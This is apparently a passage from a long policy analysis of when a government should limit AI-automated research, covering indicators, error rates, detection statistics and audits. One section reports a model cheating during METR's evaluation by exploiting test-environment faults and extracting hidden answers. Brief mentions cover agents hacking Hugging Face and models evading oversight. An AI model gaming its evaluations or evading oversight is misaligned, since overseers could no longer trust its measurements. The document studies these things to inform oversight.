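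The model is about using a technology, with growth of a few percent a year and a danger that takes decades to appear, so the 40 or 60 years are not a timetable for AI research. But the model does undermine the argument that faster progress must make a delay less worthwhile because people have more to gain.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however much it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where people can learn only by using it. His model has two periods, and wider adoption of AI in the first makes a signal of harm more likely.

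For example, suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 unit per period but, if it is harmful, also does 9 units of damage. Someone who could learn nothing from using it should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below one in nine, or about 11 percent. Now suppose a period of full use would reveal any harm, and people could then stop. Harmless AI would bring 2 units of benefit over two periods, while harmful AI would do a net 8 units of harm before people stopped using it. Ignoring discounting, adoption is then worthwhile up to a 20 percent probability of harm, so the chance to learn is a reason to adopt AI faster.

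If people can't stop once they have started, the chance to learn favours a partial start. With the same numbers, someone who put the probability of harm at 10 percent would adopt AI fully if there were nothing to learn, but should begin at about 56 percent of full use if there were. Someone who put it at 12 percent should begin at about 46 percent instead of refusing altogether.

During a limit on research automation, auditors could still study existing models for dangerous tendencies, and engineers could improve security. But the best evidence on whether the feedback loop accelerates comes from giving AI more of the research to do and watching what happens. A limit that freezes automated research would cut off that evidence, so the government might know little more about this question after six months.

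In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose herself, given what she knows. If a company knows more and therefore goes slower, society does at least as well in their model as if the regulator had chosen the scale. She therefore doesn't need to know how the company learns or exactly how its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that she would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

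The proof assumes that companies tend to take more risk than society would like, and that the regulator can measure and enforce the scale. The second condition is hard to meet for automated research, because computing power alone doesn't measure its scale. Still, the idea suggests a change to the running example. The Secretary could allow small steps from the start, with a review after each, instead of freezing automated research for six months and then lifting the limit in stages. This would probably do less harm than a freeze and give the Secretary more information. But during fast acceleration, even a small step might go too far to reverse.

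### If AI spreads slowly

So far B has rested on the assumption that rapid progress inside AI companies would soon do great harm outside them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A better AI method has no effect on the economy until someone turns it into a product and people adopt it. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to notice problems and adapt. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI development.

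Chan and colleagues accept part of this argument. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Even an AI system that was superhuman at everything might have to wait for scientific experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulators' approval. AI could also speed up work on AI safety.

The argument affects the trigger in two ways. First, if society can adapt, the loss may be smaller. Cutting it from 10 units to 3 reduces B from 9 to 2 and raises the break-even probability from 10 percent to 33 percent. Second, if the harm is just as large but arrives slowly, a late warning matters less. If the limit's value halves every two years instead of every two months, being six months late raises the break-even probability only from 10 percent to 12 percent, so the government would have time to wait for better evidence.

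The argument's main weakness is that some harms don't require wide adoption. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during internal testing. A company or state that used AI to steal secrets or seize power would not need the rest of the economy to adopt it either. Criminals may also adopt new tools faster than hospitals or banks do. ITPro reports that victims in Britain notified the authorities of more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One month's reports are weak evidence, since people may have become better at recognising AI's part in an attack, but they are some evidence against slow diffusion in cybercrime.

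The most useful evidence would be the time between an AI system first showing a dangerous ability inside a company and someone first doing serious harm with it. If that time is usually years, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what matters for the trigger, even if research accelerates. If it is weeks, B falls quickly with delay. Governments could also compare how long defenders take to fix a weakness with how long attackers take to exploit it, and check whether faster progress in software speeds up results in fields such as biology, where experiments take time. The answers may differ between fields, with little time to respond to cyberattacks and much more to adapt to changes in employment.

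A government can choose a threshold without settling the dispute. Suppose it thinks a loss of 10 units and a loss of 3 are equally likely if fast acceleration comes. It should average the losses, which gives 6.5 units, so B is 5.5 and the break-even probability is about 15 percent. Averaging the two break-even probabilities, 10 and 33 percent, would set the threshold at about 22 percent, which is too high because it gives too little weight to the larger loss.

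## How often the indicators err and how late they speak

The running example assumes that its trigger catches 54 percent of real events and fires in 8 percent of quiet periods. Nobody has observed fast acceleration, so nobody can count how often an indicator has caught it. By contrast, volcanoes have erupted often enough that the Colombian geological institute could say how often earthquakes like those at Nevado del Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions.

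### Rates without cases

Analysts could estimate a trigger's hit rate by simulating fast acceleration many times, using a growth formula like the one from Chan, Winter and colleagues, and counting how often the trigger fired in time. The estimate would be only as reliable as the formula's inputs, which are uncertain.

They could also ask experts how probable a reading would be with and without fast acceleration. Hincks and colleagues asked volcanologists similar questions about La Soufrière, though those experts had studied real eruptions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, is a step toward doing this for AI.

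A mistake in the estimated hit rate could go unnoticed for years. In the running example, the estimated average indicator score during fast acceleration is 1.5. If the true average were 1.0, the threshold of 1.40 would catch 34 percent of real events instead of 54 percent, and no amount of data from quiet periods would reveal the error.

False alarm rates are easier to estimate because there have been quiet periods, though only a few. A trigger that did not fire in any of the six half-years from 2024 through 2026 could still have a false alarm rate as high as 39 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate was no higher than 8 percent would take 36 half-years, or 18 years, without an alarm.

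A trigger that measured only the pace of AI progress could have raised a false alarm after April 2024, which makes that period a partial precedent. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, looks for acceleration using several measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. AI was doing little of the research at the time. According to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025. The pace of progress can therefore nearly double for other reasons.

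### Four triggers against the record

We can check how some plausible triggers would have behaved up to now, using Epoch's index as a rough comparison. The best score on the index rose from 150 in August 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives for the trend since 2024.

Suppose a trigger fires when AI writes more than half of the code that a company merges into its main codebase. At Anthropic, it would have fired between February 2025 and May 2026, by which time Claude's share exceeded 80 percent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's statement in early 2026 that AI generated 50 percent of new code at Google, which is right at the threshold.

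Anthropic's figure for the share of research led by AI was 26 percent in August 2026, which would have fired a trigger set at 25 percent. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. AI "leads" a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic published the figure in mid-September, so a government relying on it would have acted at least two weeks after August ended.

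METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A trigger set at eight hours, a working day, would have fired in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was about 12 hours. A trigger set at 16 hours would have fired in May, when METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

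The date of a sustained doubling of the pace is the hardest to establish. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic declared its doubling threshold met in November, days after METR's estimate came in just under two. Epoch's index had shown no doubling by September.

| Trigger | When it would have fired | Epoch's index at the time |
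|---|---|---|
| AI writes over half of merged code | Around early 2026 at Google, by May at Anthropic | About 158 in February (interpolated), on trend |
| METR time horizon over 8 hours | February 2026 | About 158 (interpolated), on trend |
| AI leads a quarter of research | August 2026 at Anthropic | 167 in early September, on trend |
| Pace of progress doubles | November 2026, by Anthropic's own account | No doubling up to September |

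We can't yet say with confidence whether any of these alarms would have been true or false. The running example's six-month window extends into 2027 for the research share and the doubled pace. The window for the code share at Google and the eight-hour horizon ended around August 2026, and Epoch's index showed a pace far below the fourfold one the example requires, so both look like false alarms under a six-month limit.

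Even that is uncertain, because public measurements miss some of the newest models. METR's estimate drew on three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The companies also interrupted some of their training during 2026, which may have slowed progress a little. A government that wanted two years' warning might consider the same alarms early but correct.

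### Three readings for one model

The time horizon looks like the most objective of these indicators, since METR sets the tasks and times people on them, but the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated. When METR (2026) tried to measure the model in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. It exploited faults in the test environment to learn what hidden tests would check, and in one task it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

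| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Would a 40-hour threshold fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Yes |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. A trigger with a threshold in hours would have fired or not depending on the scoring rule, regardless of that judgement.

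Sol is an extreme case of a wider problem. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR also corrected an error in its own calculations, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. A trigger set at 13 hours would have fired in February, and the correction in March would have shown the government that it was a false alarm.

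Ordinary readings are also imprecise. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom. Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes around ten months. So the uncertainty in one model's score can make the date when the trigger should fire uncertain by most of a year.

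METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled has similar problems. Its 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only random error. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR suggests two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

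Anthropic's version of the index also differs from Epoch's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation for the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent growth in Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding matters more to the feedback loop. That is reasonable, but coding progress is also easier to check automatically, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's concern that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement.

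Infobae also mentions METR's concern that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The choice of baseline alone can decide the result. Epoch's figures imply that its index gained about 8 points a year before April 2024. The recent pace of 16 points a year is double that, but hardly faster than the pace of 2024 and 2025. If a law specified only "twice the historical rate", officials and companies would be left to argue over which period to use. Anthropic's July wording is better because it uses the fastest earlier pace as the baseline.

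The trigger in the running example also requires AI to be the main cause of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration at Anthropic and calls that figure very uncertain. If it is right, the pace without AI's contribution would be roughly 1.2 times the old one.

### Activity and output

Activity indicators rise much faster than progress does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them 12 times as productive. The best estimate is that the company progressed at 1.9 times its old pace over the same year.

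Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses growth in code output to estimate growth in research output. He finds that an eightfold increase in lines of code implies that a researcher produces more than twice as much research, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. If AI writes longer or worse code than people did, the true figure is lower. Some of his colleagues disagree with him, and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

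Much of the gap follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/16 of the old time, so the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic ran into this problem when people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

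The pattern also holds outside AI companies. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. A trigger set at a doubling would have fired if it tracked coding activity, but not if it tracked releases.

Research activity can also rise for reasons other than AI. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as its staff used AI coding agents more. But its computing power had also grown a lot, which lets researchers run more experiments with or without AI.

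Several activity measures rising together are weaker evidence than they seem, because all of them go up when staff use AI more. Suppose the code share, the research share and staff surveys each give a reading that is twice as likely if acceleration is fast than if it isn't. If the three were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 8, which would raise the running example's prior of 4 percent to 25 percent. If all three reflect the same increase in AI use, the combined ratio is only 2 and the probability is under 8 percent. The Secretary would impose the limit in the first case and wait in the second.

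### Who reports the numbers

Companies produce most of these figures about themselves. Anthropic built its research index from Slack messages and other internal records, and it used its own models to rate how much of each task AI had done. A model may make the same mistakes when judging work as when doing it. If Anthropic switched to a newer model, the measured share could change even if the work did not. Human reviewers could check a random sample each month, and the company could re-rate old records whenever it changed the model.

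Moderate errors in the index would not change the date of the alarm much. The share rose by about 5 percentage points a month from March to August, so if the ratings were 5 points too generous, the trigger would have fired about a month early. The bigger uncertainty is how strongly a true 25 percent would indicate fast acceleration.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence, and have proved unreliable both for showing that AI greatly speeds up research and for showing that it doesn't. METR dismissed the twelvefold estimate as very weak evidence because it came from informal, low-effort staff polls. In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used to argue that automation risk was low. It found the survey largely uninformative, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

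The running example leaves the declaration to the Secretary because companies can gain from making their research look more or less automated than it is. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that strong results will help companies with marketing and recruitment, and that weak ones may go unpublished. They also warn that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that researchers may play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations.

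An indicator may therefore become less reliable once a government attaches a penalty to it. Engineers could submit AI-written code under their own names, or managers could divide a project so that a person nominally leads each part. AI companies can also change the threshold, and in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects them to do so if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The change may well be justified, but a government relying on the company's definition would lose its trigger.

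Outside evaluators help, but companies still control what those evaluators see or publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions at their request, but it cautions that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the heavy redactions in METR's November report. He argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That may be true, and it is a good reason to give the evidence to a government body in confidence.

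### What other metrics would add

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which would be harder to inflate than a survey result or a code count. Companies already record much of the information for their budgets and taxes.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| How the company divides its computing power | Growth in AI used inside the company, compared with AI serving customers | More efficient models, or changes in customer demand |
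| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Spending moves from salaries to computers | Larger training runs or dearer chips |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time writing code, more directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| AI permission lists | AI may launch training runs or change production code without approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | A large, sustained fall | Better data or larger-scale training |

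The main benefit would come from combining the indicators. A rise in the share of code written by AI might mean only that AI writes a lot of code nobody needs. If computing power also moved toward internal AI, researchers stopped writing code, and the company let AI start training runs by itself, automation would be a much better explanation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics, including how computing power is divided and the spending share.

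These metrics would still be better evidence of automation than of acceleration. Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that most of them also measure what has already happened. They add that one remaining human task, such as choosing research directions, could hold back progress when AI does almost everything else. Automating that task would barely change the metrics but might speed up progress dramatically.

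Amdahl's law shows how misleading the percentage of work automated could be. Suppose AI-led work took no time and people did the rest at their old speed. With 26 percent of the old workload automated, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. It would go 4 times as fast at 75 percent, 10 times at 90 percent and 20 times at 95 percent, so the last 5 percentage points would add far more speed than the first 26. This calculation ignores shortages of computing power and AI's help with the remaining tasks, but a threshold of one quarter is far below the 75 percent at which automation alone could quadruple the pace.

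### Detecting a change of pace

Measuring progress directly avoids the problem of interpreting activity. But progress is uneven from month to month, so it takes time to tell a real acceleration from a few good months. The standard method for telling them apart is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspections. It adds up weak evidence month by month until there is enough to raise an alarm.

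Suppose an index normally gains 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, and we want to detect a doubling to 30 a year, or 2.5 a month. Assume that random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points affects each month's gain, independently of other months. The rule works as follows:

1. Record the month's gain.
2. Give it a score of (1.25 / 2²) × (gain − 1.875). This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the doubled pace and the old one. The score is positive if the gain is above 1.875, halfway between the two averages, and negative if it is below.
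3. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that years of ordinary progress can't build up a deficit that would hide a later acceleration.
4. Raise the alarm when the total passes a chosen threshold, h.

Here are six invented months:

| Month | Gain | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
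| 4 | −0.5 | −0.74 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.35 | 1.76 |

The gains average 2.67 a month, slightly more than the doubled pace, but the total has reached only 1.76. Whether that is enough depends on how many false alarms the government will accept.

A simple choice is to set h to the natural logarithm of the number of months wanted between false alarms. For one false alarm in ten years, that is ln(120), or 4.79. After a real doubling, the score averages 1.25² / (2 × 2²), or 0.195, which statisticians call the information per month. The time needed to detect the doubling is then roughly

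delay ≈ ln(months between false alarms) / information per month

or 4.79 / 0.195, about 25 months. Allowing one false alarm in two years cuts this to about 16.

The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. With h at 4.79, false alarms would actually occur about once a century, so a government that accepts one every ten years can use a lower threshold of about 2.6. The last column below includes this adjustment, calculated with a more exact approximation by the statistician David Siegmund.

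| Monthly noise | False alarms allowed | Delay by the simple formula | Delay with h adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | One in 10 years | 25 months | 12 months |
| 2 points | One in 2 years | 16 months | 6 months |
| 1 point | One in 10 years | 6 months | 5 months |
| 1 point | One in 2 years | 4 months | 3 months |

Halving the noise shortens the delay more than accepting five times as many false alarms does, which is a strong reason to pay for better measurement. The effect is large because the information gained each month is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so halving the noise quadruples the information.

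Both sets of delays assume that each month's noise is independent. In real indexes it isn't, because the best score stays flat until a company releases a better model, then jumps. Several companies may also release models in the same month, and Epoch may revise old scores. The calculation also treats the old pace as known, although the argument over baselines shows that it isn't. Real delays could therefore be longer than those in the table.

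We can still apply the method to Epoch's index, which gained 17 points in the 13 months to September 2026. We would expect a gain of about 16 points at the old pace and about 33 at double that pace. With the assumed noise of 2 points a month, a gain of 17 is about ten times as probable at the old pace as at the doubled one. This is fairly good evidence against a doubling that lasted all 13 months, but it doesn't rule out one that began in the summer. It is also consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic, since one company can speed up while the best score across all companies stays on trend.

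Larger changes are quicker to detect. In the running example, the pace rises fourfold, to 5 points a month on this index. With the original noise and one false alarm in ten years, a CUSUM rule tuned to that pace would detect the change in about two and a half months. If the limit loses half its value every two months, as assumed earlier, it could by then prevent less than half of the loss.

A government could look for a doubling instead, but the warning might still not come before the pace quadruples. If progress followed the growth formula from Chan, Winter and colleagues, the overall pace would go from double to fourfold in under four months. By a rough calculation, the doubling alarm would come at about the time the pace quadrupled, and any delay in testing models or publishing results would make it later. A trigger that waits for proof from an index of outcomes may therefore fire too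 late for a limit to do much good.

The share of code written by AI could have triggered a warning at Google about nine months before METR reported a near-doubling at Anthropic. But AI could write most code without fast acceleration ever following. Suppose AI is certain to write most code before fast acceleration and has an 80 percent chance of doing so even without it. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.25, which raises the probability of fast acceleration from 4 percent to about 5. That is well short of the 10 percent needed for a six-month limit, though it might justify a milder response.

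## Using cheap early triggers to learn more

A reading that raises the probability of fast acceleration from 4 percent to 5 doesn't justify restricting research for six months, but it may justify finding out more. Alongside the trigger for restrictions, a government can add an early trigger with a low threshold and a cheap response, such as requiring a report or sending auditors into a company. The early trigger will mostly fire when nothing is wrong. That is acceptable if each response costs little and leaves the Secretary of Commerce better informed when she has to decide about the limit.

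### What better evidence is worth

The value of information is how much learning something before deciding reduces expected loss. In the running example, a missed warning carries a loss of 9 units, a needless limit carries a loss of 1, and the prior probability of fast acceleration is 4 percent. It is enough to count these two errors, because a perfectly informed Secretary would make neither.

Without any indicator, her best choice is never to impose the limit, and her expected loss is 0.04 × 9, or 0.36 units per six-month period. If she knew for certain whether fast acceleration was coming, her loss would be zero. The most any report or audit could be worth to her is therefore 0.36 units per period, or $18 billion if a needless limit costs $50 billion.

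Real evidence is imperfect. The running example's indicator has a separation of 1.5, meaning that scores average 1.5 standard deviations higher with fast acceleration than without it. Suppose an early trigger brings auditors into the companies, and what they learn raises the separation to 2.5. With a separation of d, a score of x has a likelihood ratio of e^(dx − d²/2). The Secretary still needs a ratio of 2.67, so her threshold is

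x = (ln 2.67 + d²/2) / d

With d at 2.5, that is (0.98 + 3.125) / 2.5, or 1.64. The two bell curves then give the error rates.

| | No indicator | Separation 1.5 | Separation 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Miss rate | 100% | 46.2% | 19.6% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Loss from misses (0.04 × 9 × miss rate) | 0.360 | 0.166 | 0.070 |
| Loss from false alarms (0.96 × 1 × false alarm rate) | 0 | 0.077 | 0.048 |
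| **Expected loss** | **0.360** | **0.243** | **0.119** |

The original indicator is worth 0.117 units (0.360 − 0.243). The auditors' access is worth up to another 0.125 units, the difference between the last two totals before rounding. That is an eighth of the cost of one needless limit, or about $6 billion every six months, before subtracting the cost of the access.

The figure of 2.5 assumes that the auditors' evidence has a separation of 2 by itself and that its errors are independent of the original indicator's. The combined separation is then the square root of the sum of the squares, √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. If the auditors relied partly on the same company records, they would add less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of errors, the separation would rise only to about 2.1, and the access would be worth 0.078 units.

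Even a small improvement in the separation, from 1.5 to 1.6, saves 0.014 units, or about $700 million per period. By comparison, IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. That budget doesn't include what the companies would spend or the secrets they might lose, but the difference is large enough to cover a lot of both.

Information is worth most when the Secretary is least sure what to do. At a probability of 10 percent, the break-even point, perfect information is worth 0.9 units, two and a half times its value at 4 percent. Its value falls at probabilities above 10 percent, because she would usually be right to impose the limit anyway.

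### Two thresholds

Doctors have a rule for when to look for more evidence. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds on the probability of disease for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. Below the lower threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, it is so likely that she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should order the test and follow the result.

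Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas that include the cost of the test. If we call that cost t, and use the test's own hit rate and false alarm rate, they are

lower = (false alarm rate × C + t) / (false alarm rate × C + hit rate × B)

upper = ((1 − false alarm rate) × C − t) / ((1 − false alarm rate) × C + (1 − hit rate) × B)

In the running example, we assume that auditors give a yes-or-no verdict with a hit rate of 84 percent and a false alarm rate of 16 percent. These rates follow from a separation of 2 with the cut-off halfway between the averages. We also assume that each audit costs 0.02 units, or $1 billion, which is far more than the auditors' salaries because it allows for disruption and leaks.

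- lower = (0.16 + 0.02) / (0.16 + 0.84 × 9) = 2.3 percent
- upper = (0.84 − 0.02) / (0.84 + 0.16 × 9) = 36 percent

So the Secretary should do nothing if the probability is below 2.3 percent, send auditors if it is between 2.3 and 36 percent, and impose the limit immediately above 36 percent. These thresholds correspond to scores of 0.37 and 2.49 on the original indicator. If AI writes most of a company's code, she might infer a probability of 5 percent, which would be enough to send auditors.

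| | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| How often auditors go in | Never | 36% of periods |
| Hit rate of the limit | 54% | 76% |
| False alarm rate of the limit | 8% | 6% |
| Expected loss, including audits | 0.243 | 0.154 |

The limit now catches more real events and raises fewer false alarms. This requires an audit roughly every 17 months, and 92 percent of the audits would take place when no fast acceleration was coming.

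Keeping auditors in the companies permanently might be better still. If that also added 0.02 units of loss per period, the total expected loss would be 0.119 + 0.02, or 0.139. The Secretary could then weigh the auditors' evidence together with the indicator, instead of following a verdict.

These results assume that the auditors answer at once. Suppose they need two months, by which time the limit has lost half its gross value and B has fallen from 9 to 4. The lower threshold rises to 5.1 percent. To find the upper one, compare the net benefit of the two choices:

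- impose the limit now: 9p − (1 − p)
- audit first: 0.84 × 4p − 0.16 × (1 − p) − 0.02

They are equal when p is 12.7 percent. Above that, the Secretary should impose the limit first and audit while it is in force. She should now wait for auditors only when p is between 5.1 and 12.7 percent, where before the range was 2.3 to 36 percent. The 5 percent from the code share is now slightly too low to justify an audit. If the auditors gave her a probability instead of a verdict, she could demand stronger evidence when the event seemed unlikely, and a slow audit would be worth ordering once p reached about 2 percent.

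### Early triggers in use

Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the two research levels in its safety framework to catch a model that might reach one of those levels before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the research level, consults experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. It may also test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if AI is progressing too fast for its safety margin.

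In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less than severe harm. Their purpose is to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post Google updated that month. None of these levels measures research automation. The one Google groups with automated research concerns stealth. It applies when Google can't rule out that a model could evade basic oversight and significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk from the model, including from its use inside the company.

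Google's framework gives no figures on how often its alerts have fired or been right. It lets the company move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the real threshold. This is a sensible way to correct a badly placed alert, but a company that disliked interruptions could move the alert threshold every time a model reached it. The framework also ties the full assessment to a model's first external release, when the model may already have been doing research inside the company for weeks.

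Humanitarian agencies have a longer record with early triggers, which they adopted after repeatedly acting too late. Forecasters gave 11 months of warning before the 2011 famine in southern Somalia. Donors covered only 47 percent of the international appeal during several months of urgent warnings, but within two months of the famine declaration, their total contributions exceeded the original appeal. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) attributes this pattern partly to the fear of acting "in vain", since officials who spend money on a disaster that doesn't happen may have to answer for it.

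A disaster relief agency can decide in advance what to do at each forecast probability, set aside the money, and name who must act. It first rules out anything that people couldn't finish before the disaster. Volunteers can clear drainage canals after a seasonal forecast of heavy rain, for example, but not two hours before a storm. The agency then reserves more expensive actions for higher probabilities, so a low probability of flooding might lead to a practice drill but not an evacuation. In 2008, the Red Cross stocked supplies in West Africa early because of a seasonal forecast, and when floods came, supplies were available in about 2 days instead of 40.

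The best performance figures are for a British flood warning service, where flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories (25 percent) in the areas studied. Emergency responders said that if fewer than 70 percent of warnings were right, they could do nothing beyond raising awareness. That threshold seems too strict for cheap measures. The German Red Cross's *Together We Stand* cites estimates that each dollar spent on preparation saves $4 to $7 in relief. If those savings arise only when disaster strikes, preparing is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above 25 percent using the lower estimate, or above 14 percent using the higher one.

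The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) approves money for such plans up to five years ahead, according to its *Anticipatory Pillar of the DREF*. The plans cover disasters that happen about once in five years. PreventionWeb's *Financing the forecast-based early action protocols* explains that each plan has separate budgets for staying ready, storing supplies and acting. Only the money for acting is held until the trigger is met. A government could similarly hire auditors, give them security clearances and draft their terms of access now, so that they can start work as soon as an early trigger is met.

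In early 2024, Bangladesh used such a plan for a heatwave for the first time. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre reports that the IFRC sent just under 500,000 Swiss francs to help 124,000 people, or about 4 francs each. The response was cheap, but we can't tell from these figures how often the triggers are right. Since 2022 the IFRC has also offered a simpler kind of plan with looser requirements for forecasts and triggers. The IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) finds this kind of plan attractive for hazards other than weather. AI research automation is similar to those hazards, since nobody can forecast it as accurately as a rainstorm, and a government that waited for a well-tested trigger would have no early trigger.

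The International Health Regulations show the trouble with having only one alarm level. Under the 2005 rules, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) could either declare an international health emergency or not. In January 2020, experts advising on the new coronavirus were divided over whether to recommend a declaration, and they asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The WHO declared an emergency a week later. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a "pandemic emergency" level for an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. This level is above the old one, so it can strengthen the response to an emergency but doesn't make the first warning any earlier. It is also too new to have much of a record.

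A warning level needs a response as well as a definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes levels from 0 to 5 for signs that AI systems are escaping human control. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several incidents in real use. The institute leaves detailed countermeasures to later publications. Until they exist, an official who learned that AI had reached level 3 would have no instructions to follow.

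### Measures worth taking even if the risk is low

IFP proposes five criteria for policies that governments can adopt before they know whether automated research is dangerous. Reports and auditors meet these criteria better than the six-month limit does, although the judgements below are rough.

| IFP's criterion | Mandatory reports | Embedded auditors | Six-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm | Yes, if confined to the most advanced research | Yes, if auditors stay out of ordinary products | Partly, since it also blocks harmless research |
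| Barely slows the spread of existing AI | Yes | Yes | Mostly, since companies can still serve customers |
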